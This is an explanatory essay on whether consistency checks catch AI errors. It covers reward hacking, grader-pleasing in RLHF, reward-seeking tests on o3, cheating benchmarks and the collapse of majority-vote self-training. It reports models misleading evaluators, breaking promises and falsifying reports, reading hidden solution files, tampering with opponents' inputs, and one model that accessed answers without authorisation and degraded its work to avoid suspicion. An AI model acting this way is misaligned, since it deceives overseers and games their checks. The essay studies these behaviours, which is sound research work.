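Suppose a tester asks for the same sum in three wordings, and the correct answer is 17. The rules are that the second answer minus the first is 0 and that the third minus the second is 0. A model that answers 19 all three times satisfies both rules, because every answer is too high by 2 and the subtraction cancels the error.

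The null space of a set of rules is the collection of all errors that cancel out in this way. In this example, it contains (2, 2, 2), (−5, −5, −5) and every other error that shifts all three answers by the same amount. It doesn't contain (0, 0, 2), which would make the third answer differ from the second. The null space depends only on the rules, so a tester can work it out before asking the model anything.

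Song proves that no method can detect an error in the null space from the rule violations alone. Adding such an error to the correct answers doesn't change the result of any rule, so any method receives the same information with or without the error and can't respond differently. Suppose the model answers 19 three times and the truth could be either 17 or 19. An estimate of 18 is off by 1 in both cases, and any other estimate is off by more than 1 in at least one of them.

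The theorem covers rules that only add answers or multiply them by fixed numbers. Bayes' rule multiplies one answer by another, and for such rules Song proves only more limited results about small errors. But the forecaster with the four scenarios shows that false answers can also satisfy Bayes' rule.

### When a tester can recover the correct answers

A tester can still use consistency rules to locate errors if they assume that only a few answers are wrong. If three wordings of a question get the answers 17, 17 and 19, and at most one answer is wrong, then the third is wrong and should be 17. If two wordings get 17 and 19, the tester can't tell which answer is wrong, even with the same assumption.

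Song's recovery condition explains the difference. A tester can correct every possible set of up to k wrong answers if and only if every error affecting 2k answers or fewer can be detected from the rules or the outside evidence. The number is 2k because the tester has to choose between two explanations that each have up to k wrong answers, and the explanations can differ in up to 2k places. With two wordings, an equal shift affects two answers and can't be detected, so the tester can't reliably correct even one mistake. With three wordings, an equal shift affects three answers. That is more than the two allowed for when k is 1, so the shift doesn't prevent the tester from correcting one mistake.

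Song also measures how easy recovery is, using the quantity

γₖ = the smallest value of √(|Dh|² + |Ah|²) / |h|.

Here h is any nonzero error that affects at most 2k answers, Dh is its effect on the rules, and Ah is its effect on the outside evidence. The vertical bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. If γₖ is 0, some such error has no effect on either the rules or the evidence. If γₖ is positive but small, slight inaccuracies in the rules or the evidence can hide a large error. When these inaccuracies total at most ε, the recovered answers are off by at most 2ε/γₖ. No method can guarantee an error below ε/γₖ unless the tester has a limit on how large the errors can be.

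For two wordings without outside evidence, γ₁ is 0. If the tester learns the correct answer to one of them, γ₁ rises to about 0.62.

Outside evidence can also expose an error that all the answers share. If the tester learns that the first of the three answers should be 17, the other two should be 17 as well, because the three must be equal, so the model's 19 is wrong in every case. Extra wordings help catch isolated mistakes, as the step from two to three showed, but they can't expose an error that affects every wording equally, because the model would answer 19 to those too.

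Exact duplicates of a rule add even less. Song divides a rule's weight among its copies, so duplication leaves γₖ unchanged by definition. Even without that convention, copying a rule would not help catch an error that has no effect on it.

How much outside evidence helps also depends on which answer it covers. Suppose there are four questions, and the rules compare the answers to the first three with each other but never with the answer to the fourth. If only one answer is wrong and it is among the first three, the tester can already correct it, so learning the right answer to one of those three questions doesn't help. Learning the right answer to the fourth lets the tester correct the mistake whichever answer is wrong.

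The outside evidence has to be right. In one of Song's examples, the model correctly answers 42 every time, but a faulty source gives 43, and a tester who trusts the source replaces correct answers with wrong ones. A model's criticism of its own answer doesn't count as outside evidence, since it may contain the same mistake.

### How much the experiments show

Song tested the theory on artificial data and on small language models. In the artificial data, a shared error designed to lie in the null space produced violations of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. In another test, with twelve answers in six separate pairs, γ₁ stayed at 0 until every pair had a known answer, then rose to 0.524. These tests check that the calculations match the theory, but their results follow from the mathematics and are not evidence of how real models behave.

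Song tested language models on 128 arithmetic problems and 64 short programming tasks. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 families of 2024, and the largest had 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Song took a wrong answer that a model had given, placed it among three correct ones, and tried to recover the correct set under ten arrangements of rules and outside evidence.

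One comparison tested the example of the three linked answers and the separate fourth. For the two smallest models, recovery was full in 69% to 89% of cases without outside evidence, depending on the model and the task. Outside evidence about one of the linked answers did not change these rates, while evidence about the separate answer raised them to 100%. Across all ten arrangements, a higher γ₁ went with more accurate recovery (rank correlation of about 0.45).

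This is good evidence that placement matters when exactly one answer is wrong. It doesn't test the null-space theorem on real errors, because Song put only one wrong answer in each set, which ruled out shared errors. In the models' original answers, the assumption of a single mistake often failed. Phi-3-mini got all four versions of an arithmetic problem wrong 62.5% of the time, and the largest model did so about 8% of the time. Four wrong answers may still contradict each other. Song describes counting the cases in which they agreed, but gives no figure. The theorem shows that consistency rules would miss such errors, but not how often they occur.

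### Do richer rules solve the problem?

One could object that these examples use too few rules. Paleka and colleagues expect it to be difficult to satisfy a wide variety of rules without a consistent model of the world. Their list of ten rules supports this, since a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven but fails three. For example, the forecaster gives 50% for A, for B given A, and for A and B together, but the last should be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

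New rules can also expose errors that rewording the question misses. A model that adds 2 to every correct answer gives 19 for a sum of 17, however the question is worded. If the tester asks for three times the sum, the model answers 53 instead of 51, which contradicts its first answer because three times 19 is 57. A model whose answers are all 10% too high would pass this test, with 18.7 and 56.1. It would fail if the tester asked for the sum plus 10, because it would answer 29.7, while 18.7 plus 10 is 28.7.

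Neither rule catches a model that starts from the wrong sum and then calculates correctly. Such a model answers 19 for the sum, 57 for three times the sum and 29 for the sum plus 10. These answers satisfy both rules because each rule only checks how one answer relates to another.

Consistency checks cannot detect the error when a model has a complete and coherent but false picture of its subject. Suppose a die lands on six half the time, with the other five numbers equally likely, and a forecaster treats it as fair. The forecaster gives a six a chance of 1/6, an even number 1/2, a six given an even number 1/3, and two sixes in a row 1/36. The true chances are 1/2, 7/10, 5/7 and 1/4, so all four answers are wrong. But they would all be right for a fair die, so any rule that rejected them would also reject correct answers about a fair die. A tester could use such a rule only with outside evidence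 that this die isn't fair.

The reply from Paleka and colleagues is therefore right about the need for a consistent model of the world, but such a model can still be false. The rules can expose a consistent but false model only if they connect the AI's answers to something the tester already knows.

In chess, consistency rules can exclude every wrong set of answers. An engine that valued every position at 0, a draw, would pass all four of the rules that Fluri and colleagues applied to Leela, since 0 stays the same when someone rotates the board, swaps the sides or plays a move. But the rules of chess settle the value of a finished game, and a player in checkmate has lost. The tester can add the rule that a position is worth as much to a player as the best position that player can reach in one move. Because the draw rules make every game end eventually, working backwards from the finished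 games settles the value of every earlier position, and only the correct values satisfy all of these rules. In principle, then, any wrong set of values breaks a rule somewhere, but a tester may still miss errors because nobody can check that many positions.

Forecasting questions usually have no such known endpoint until the events happen. In other fields, running a program or checking a proof can provide one.

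Richer rules can't settle everything, but they still help catch isolated errors. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a king's death but the right year for his successor's accession. Asking about both may expose a contradiction. To remain consistent, the model would also have to change the year of the accession, and then perhaps the dates of the new king's first laws and treaties. As the tester links more answers together, an error has to affect more of them to avoid detection, so the errors that survive will tend to be broad.

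This affects where outside evidence is most useful. If the tester expects only a few isolated mistakes, Song's condition favours checking answers that the rules don't connect to any others. If the tester is worried about a broad error, checking an answer from a large connected group makes more sense, because an error that shifts the whole group will show up in any member.

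## How optimising a flawed measure produces errors that hang together

A grader with a false belief can cause errors across many linked answers. Suppose a delivery company trains a model to answer its drivers' questions, and a clerk marks the answers. The clerk thinks the river bridge is closed, although it reopened last month. The clerk therefore marks the long way round as the correct route to the hospital, accepts 50 minutes and rejects 20 as the length of the trip, and accepts "no" when a driver asks whether a van leaving at 11:30 can arrive by noon. A model that learns to score well will give all three answers. All three are wrong, but they agree with each other because they all follow from the belief that the bridge is closed.

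When a grader is careless, random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of marks. A grader who misreads certain questions could teach the model lasting wrong answers, but nothing would make those answers fit together. Whether a model's errors fit together therefore depends partly on whether its grader's errors do.

### What training makes more common

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task and a grader scores them. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for what this does to a behaviour that appears in some of the attempts:

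Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here Δθ is the push a behaviour receives from one batch of attempts, π is the share of attempts that contain it, and Ā is its advantage, meaning how far those attempts score above the average. The constant κη depends on the training recipe. A behaviour found in 20% of attempts gets a push 20 times as strong as one found in 1% with the same advantage. An exploit the model rarely tries therefore spreads slowly at first and then faster. It slows again when nearly every attempt contains it, because those attempts then score close to the average. In the report, a behaviour's frequency before this stage of training, combined with its advantage, predicted its later spread better than frequency alone.

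A behaviour can spread without anyone rewarding it on purpose. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a simulation in which the reward depends only on the quality of an action. One trait had no effect on the reward but tended to accompany good actions. It still became more common, while traits that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer.

The clerk's marking therefore removes visible contradictions, but it also rewards faults that match the clerk's own mistakes, so those faults become more common. After enough training, most of the remaining errors should be ones the clerk misses or shares, and they should recur whenever the marks differ from the truth in the same way.

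A medical example shows how regular such errors can be. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall a program that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognize which hospital took the picture. That works as long as pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another. A healthy patient at the hospital with more pneumonia may get the wrong diagnosis, and a second X-ray taken there is no safeguard, since it carries the same clue. (Such errors are part of a model's bias, which also includes steady errors that have nothing to do with a flawed measure.)

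A weak point in this reasoning is that a grader who marks each answer separately never sees that two answers conflict, so the marks don't directly reward the model for making them agree. The clerk's three answers about the bridge agree only because they all come from one belief. Some developers do reward agreement directly, by treating the majority among a model's own answers as correct.

### Which proxies are hackable

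Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that can lead a system astray. They call a complete rule for how to act a policy, written π, and the average total reward it earns J(π). Let J₁ be the reward the designers really care about and J₂ the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

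J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the proxy gives the higher score to the worse policy.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

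Training on the proxy can move the robot from the second row to the first, which raises its score from 0 to 1 and halves its value to the owner.

Leaving something out of the reward is not always harmful. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms, so cleaning an extra rewarded room at least makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty. Wrong weights can also be harmless if they are not too far off. Suppose the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2, but the robot gets 1 for each. Any two rooms are still worth more than any single one, so counting rooms never reverses the owner's ranking. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot scores 2 for the attic and bedroom and 1 for the kitchen alone, although the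 owner would prefer the kitchen.

These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that omits only the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else earns 0.5 a day, which is also its true value. One that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 40% of days earns only 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 in true value. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This remains true if the robot is limited to policies that come close to the best possible score, or to policies that are nearly free of randomness.

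The theorem doesn't show that a hackable proxy will cause reward hacking in practice. Such a proxy ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, but training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it also counts policies that no robot would ever find. For example, a robot that solved climate change but neglected the dishes would score badly on dishwashing and very well on what people care about, but it isn't a concern if training never finds that policy. They also cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimizing a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, so the designers may have come to trust the proxy by the time the true reward collapses and the proxy keeps rising.

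The definition doesn't mention consistency, but it does show that the gap between the score and the intended result is always in the same place. As with the copied homework, whoever trusts the score holds the false belief. An owner who relies on the score will be wrong about the kitchen every day, and so also about whether it is fit to cook in and whether the house is ready for guests.

### Reporting what a person would believe

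Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a more troubling version in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The system has predicted this, so it represents the theft somewhere in its calculations. The owners have trained it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask what would make it answer truthfully.

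The problem arises because people can reward only answers that look right to them. In cases they fully understand, the system can earn top marks either by reporting what it has worked out about the vault or by reporting what it predicts a person watching the camera would believe. The two answers are the same when the person is right. If the camera fooled the markers in some training examples, predicting their belief earns the higher score.

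The argument also requires that training produce a system that predicts what people would believe. This might happen because a system trained on human writing has already learned a great deal about how people reason, while its internal description of the vault may not correspond neatly to any human concept. Translating that description into plain answers could therefore be harder to learn than predicting beliefs. Experiments could prove this wrong, since it is a claim about which solution training is likely to find.

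The remaining premise is that the person's beliefs are consistent with one another. Someone who trusts the camera will say that the diamond is on its stand, nobody broke in, the lock held and there is nothing to claim from the insurer. All of these claims can be false without contradicting each other. If the person's beliefs come from a single set of weighted scenarios, as the coherent forecaster's did, a system that copies them exactly will satisfy every rule that the person's answers satisfy.

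But people's beliefs often don't fit together. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda and found that most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model that copied these judgements would break a rule of probability, and a consistency check would catch the error.

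A model also usually has more than one grader. If one clerk thinks the bridge is closed and another knows it is open, and they mark different kinds of question, the model may learn to give the long route from one and the short travel time from the other. The same can happen with a single person who sees different evidence for different questions. Someone who sees only the camera picture will believe the diamond is there, but would believe it is gone if they saw only the weight sensor reading. A model that predicts what the person would believe in each case will give both answers. A model may also contradict itself because it predicts those beliefs badly.

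On this argument, such answers should be only about as consistent as the people whose judgements the model learned to predict, in the situations where those people marked its answers. Developers who then penalize the remaining contradictions may still not get true answers, because a model can remove a contradiction by predicting what a more careful person looking at the same screen would believe.

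### Do models learn to please the grader?

An early experiment supports part of this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models using human feedback, so that people's preferences determined the reward. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs, and human evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, the evaluators approved more answers, but no more of the answers were correct. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. Some models defended wrong answers with invented evidence or with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Some wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators ran.

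The models in that experiment are now very old, and an evaluator with more time would have caught more of the errors. The experiment also doesn't show why the models did this. A model might have learned a few persuasive habits without any concept of a grader, much as the pneumonia program learned to recognise hospitals without any concept of a hospital.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tried to separate these possibilities. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model that aims at either behaves the same way. To tell the two aims apart, the researchers had to change what the model believed about the grader.

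Stating a belief in the prompt doesn't work well. When the researchers described an open conflict between users and a grader, some models recognized a test and chose the side they thought the tester would approve of. So the researchers generated about 4,600 documents for each belief and trained the model on them. The documents included news articles, internal memos and textbook passages, all describing a world in which the belief was true.

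The experiment used preferences that don't matter, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader favours double quotes and its leadership single quotes, and another copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. If the first uses double quotes far more often than the second, the model gives more weight to the grader's supposed preference than to the leadership's. The two preferences had to conflict because a model that learns only about the grader's may reason that users probably share it, and then follow it to please the users.

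To check the method, they trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers blame that version's training rather than the method, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

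They then examined four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to favour the grader over each of the other parties grew during training. Its preferences among users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less, so it had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

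A further experiment was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
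| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. A second test, in which the model could get ahead by falsifying a report to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The early snapshot broke its promise much more often before it had read any of the documents, so the documents probably made honesty more prominent in both conditions. The difference in rates between the two beliefs is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

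Models trained to hack their rewards were also more sensitive to the grader. On one coding preference, the ordinary open OpenAI model shifted toward the grader's side by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that outside researchers had trained to hack its rewards shifted by 86. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

None of these experiments measured whether the models' wrong answers agreed with each other, so they offer only indirect evidence. A model that aims to satisfy a single grader, as the model trained by the clerk did, has the same target for every answer. But a model that keeps or breaks its promise depending on clues about who is watching may give conflicting answers when those clues change. A tester could look for this by asking the same question twice with different clues, if the model doesn't recognize the test.

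Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately made its solution worse before submitting it, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It made the exploit look plausible by choosing errors that fit what a reviewer would expect to see.

### Why varied training might favour a general strategy

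Modern models train on many kinds of task, which may affect whether they learn separate tricks or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 training updates equally among 100 kinds of task. At most 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind, while all 10,000 can reinforce the general habit, as long as what the model learns on one kind of task carries over to the others. If all 10,000 updates covered only one kind of task, they could reinforce the trick as often as the habit, and the trick might be easier to find.

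Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, turns this reasoning into a mathematical framework that separates the pressures making a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a much simpler model, in which reward-seeking can win out even if it is extremely rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied training must be.

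The prediction covers any strategy that works across tasks, including honest effort to do what the user asked. Whether reward-seeking or honest effort gains more depends on how often graders reward something other than what the user asked for. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that models will develop any of them. It adds that developers may be able to make well-behaved motives earn almost as much reward.

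### Evidence for a patchwork of separate exploits

The blogger vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found no pull toward the grader. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its training differs from o3's, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does mean that reinforcement learning of this kind need not produce a reward-seeker.

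*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger body of contrary evidence, from text-based games with planted opportunities to cheat. The model plays a game such as Wordle or Battleship and can browse a set of files. In some games, one of the files contains the solution, or the game's code contains a bug that the player can exploit. In two-player games, the model may find a file with its opponent's instructions, or one that lets it add text to what the opponent reads. A program records whether the model uses these opportunities, so nobody has to judge its intentions from a transcript.

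One study tested twelve models on 21 games. If each model had a steady tendency to exploit whatever raised its score, the models that cheated often in one way should also have cheated often in the others.

| Model | Read the solution | Exploited a bug | Read opponent's instructions | Added text for opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
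| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Average of all twelve | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

The rates for reading the solution and reading the opponent's instructions correlate at only about 0.18 across the twelve models. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. The bug column is weaker evidence for this, because each figure comes from about 25 runs, and chance alone could produce most of the differences between models.

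Raising the stakes had little effect on most models' cheating either. The researchers told some models that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or that they would be replaced if they failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less under this pressure, whereas a model with a strong general drive for reward might cheat more.

Within a single session, an exploit can be very stable where it works, even though it is weak evidence of what the same model will do in another kind of game. In runs of ten Wordle games that the model could remember, the model often took several games to find the file with the solution, but once it had used the file, it almost always did so again.

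A model that consistently pursues a high score could still cheat inconsistently, because it can use only the exploits it finds and may be good at searching through files but bad at spotting bugs. The games' instructions also didn't forbid looking at other files, so some models may have treated this as allowed, or opened a file just to see what it contained.

In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that ambiguity by making it clear from each assignment that they expected honest work. They too found large differences between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted to cheat in every professional assignment, such as preparing a document for a client, but in only 5% of creative writing tasks and 2% of board games. Some models, however, had consistently high or low rates across most categories. Grok 4.7 attempted to cheat at least 98% of the time in seven of the ten categories,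 while Claude Opus 5.5 did so at most 20% of the time in nine of them. These results suggest that how often a model attempts to cheat depends on a general tendency in the model as well as on the task.

Some of this cheating leaves plain contradictions. In one test, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities. After seven failed designs, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action. Anyone comparing the model's reasoning with its actions would notice the contradiction.

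Separate exploits can also produce answers that contradict each other. Suppose an agent has to write a program that multiplies by 3, and it has access to the tests, which use only 2, 4 and 6. The program could store the answers 6, 12 and 18 and return 0 for everything else. It would pass, and its stored answers would even satisfy the addition rule, since 2 + 4 = 6 and 6 + 12 = 18. But it would return 0 for 5, 18 for 6 and 0 for 11, although the first two answers should add up to the third. The exploit covers only the tested inputs, so checking a rule that links them to other inputs exposes it. More questions about routes and travel times would not expose the error about the closed bridge, because the model answers them from the same false belief.

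## What happens when agreement itself is rewarded

The delivery company could replace the clerk by having the model grade its own answers. For each question, the company would collect many answers from the model, treat the most common one as correct, and reward every answer that matches it. This method interests developers because it needs no answer key. But it turns a consistency check, whether the model gives the same answer each time, into the proxy measure that the model is trained on.

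### Training on a majority vote

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) describe one way to reward agreement. In each round, the model answers each of 16 problems 32 times. A program groups the answers to each problem and uses the most common answer as the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. The training algorithm then makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the next round starts with the adjusted model.

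None of these steps uses the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer A to a question 45% of the time, the right answer B 35% of the time and another wrong answer C 20% of the time. A wins the vote, so training makes A more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the share that each update aims at:

p′ = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

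Here p is the current share of the commonest answer and p′ is its new share. The number r is always above 1, and it is larger when the training settings let the model move further from its previous behaviour. If r is 2, the shares change like this:

| Updates | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 62.1% | 24.1% | 13.8% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 14.9% | 8.5% |
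| 4 | 92.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |

The model's average reward, the share of answers that match the majority, rises from 45% to 93%, while its accuracy falls from 35% to under 5%. If B had started with 45% and A with 35%, the same arithmetic would have raised accuracy from 45% to 93%. In practice each update moves the model only part of the way to p′, so the change takes more rounds.

He and colleagues prove that the share of the initial majority answer approaches 100% if two assumptions hold: the same answer wins every vote, and every update raises its share. The first assumption needs a large enough sample. With only 32 answers, B would outnumber A in the first vote a little under a quarter of the time, and training would then push towards B, the right answer. After A has won a few rounds, B becomes very unlikely to win a vote.

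### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on three collections of problems, using either the majority vote or, for comparison, the true answers. They then tested it on competition problems from outside those collections. Training on the majority vote worked about as well as training on the true answers for two of the collections. For all three, it raised peak accuracy to roughly double the original model's.

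The third collection, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. Then the model's reward suddenly jumped while its accuracy on the held-out tests collapsed. The model was now writing nearly random text that ended in the same answer for every problem. This strategy earns the highest possible reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Training on the easier MATH collection led to a similar collapse when it continued beyond two passes through the data.

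Poorly chosen training settings don't seem to explain this. He et al. tried five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and tuned four training settings. Performance eventually fell with nearly every combination, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates. The form of the collapse depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole output favoured very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding average certainty per word favoured padding the output with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

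Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without a collapse. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, using either majority votes or the true answers. The majority's share of the answers rose much faster under training on votes, and accuracy stopped improving once that share neared its ceiling. Across three sets of problems, average accuracy was 33% before training, 52% after training on votes and 79% after training on true answers. The 79% figure is an upper bound because the researchers trained and tested on the same problems, and the model may have memorised some of the answers.

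### Answering 0 to every question

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could fool a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem, and within a year a model had done so. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. It improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates.

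The paper prints two of the model's answers from update 846. One question asks how much sugar to add to 100 grams of water to make a solution of a given strength. The model correctly works out 68.4 grams, then gives 0 as its final answer. The other question asks for the top speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction. The model derives the right formula and again answers 0. Both answers earned full reward because every other attempt at the same question also ended in 0.

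This model would pass any test that repeats or rewords the question. It would also pass a test that asks for three times the quantity and checks that the answer triples, since three times 0 is 0. But if a tester asked for the mass of sugar plus 10 grams, a second answer of 0 would contradict the first. Anyone who read the transcript would also see that the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning.

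The case supports only a narrow version of the hypothesis that optimising a flawed measure makes errors coherent. Training removed the contradictions that the reward measured, but it also made the models' reasoning obviously contradict their answers, which the reward did not measure. The models in these experiments are small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and a more capable one might produce consistent answers in a way that is harder to detect.

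### Keeping the right answer alive

One response is to encourage exploration, so that the model keeps producing different answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how strong this encouragement must be to prevent collapse. It considers a bonus for rare answers equal to c times −log(s), where s is an answer's share of the group.

Suppose seven of eight answers agree. Each of the seven receives a reward of 1 for agreement plus a bonus of c × log(8/7), while the eighth receives only a bonus of c × log 8. The bonuses differ by c × log 7, so the eighth answer receives the higher total when c is above 1/log 7, or about 0.51 (using natural logarithms). Below that value, training continues to make the eighth answer less likely.

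They tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the most common answer was wrong on half of them. Among problems whose answers were not nearly unanimous at the start, 66% to 79% collapsed onto a single answer within 200 updates without the bonus, compared with at most 2% when c was 0.6.

| | Before training | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
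| A single answer is correct | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers is correct | not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate model's pick from 32 answers is correct | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among those the model might give, but it erased nearly all of the gain in single-answer accuracy. When a separately trained model chose the best of 32 answers, it did best with answers from the model before self-training. This kind of self-training may therefore do more harm than good for a developer who has a good way of choosing among answers.

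Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration cannot correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike. If the shares of answers A and B change smoothly during training and A starts ahead, B's share must equal A's before it can exceed it. The training rule distinguishes the answers only by their shares, so once the shares are equal, they must change at the same rate from then on. B can therefore approach A but never pass it. The bonus for rare answers fits this description because it depends only on how rare an answer is. Overturning the majority requires something that treats right and wrong answers differently.

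The proof covers a single question in isolation and ignores random variation in sampling. In a real model, training on one question also changes the answers to others. In one of Hwang and Hwang's own experiments, which used multiple-choice questions, the model's answers to some questions collapsed onto one letter and later switched to another. Such a switch could correct a mistake, but the reward does not make improvements more likely than new mistakes.

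### When agreement improves accuracy

Majority voting helps because a model's wrong answers are often scattered while its correct answers coincide. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will usually win the vote. Training on the vote then teaches the model to give in one attempt the answer it previously needed many attempts to find. In Hwang and Hwang's experiment, this raised single-answer accuracy to 48%, close to that of the majority vote before training, which was right on half of the problems.

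Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model more confident in the answers it already favored. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence instead of using a vote. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened its initial preference, whether right or wrong.

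When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, it also began to solve two problems it hadn't trained on. This is weak evidence, because the model had already corrected itself on those two problems in the earlier experiment. But it suggests that training on wrong labels can sometimes teach a model something useful, such as a more settled way of working.

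The effect of majority voting depends heavily on the starting model. Rahman and colleagues compared models from two families on mathematics and science, and found that majority voting helped only the family with extra training in mathematics.

Small sets of problems are safer than large ones. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on 30 competition problems and saw no collapse. They attribute this to the model soon settling on one answer per problem. Once all 32 attempts at a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so there is nothing left to reinforce. A large collection keeps supplying problems on which the attempts disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem is the simplest way to make them agree. Self-training is therefore better suited to adapting a model to a particular small task than to improving it indefinitely.

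### What the remedies add

Some remedies only make it harder to earn the reward by giving one answer to everything. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model label each problem once by majority vote, then kept those labels fixed. Answering 0 to every problem then earns a reward only where 0 won the original vote. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as the ordinary method did at its best. They also trained on the easiest third of the DAPO problems, which considerably delayed the collapse. They could pick these problems without an answer key by choosing those with the largest majorities. Neither remedy corrects wrong labels, which can occur even when the majority is large.

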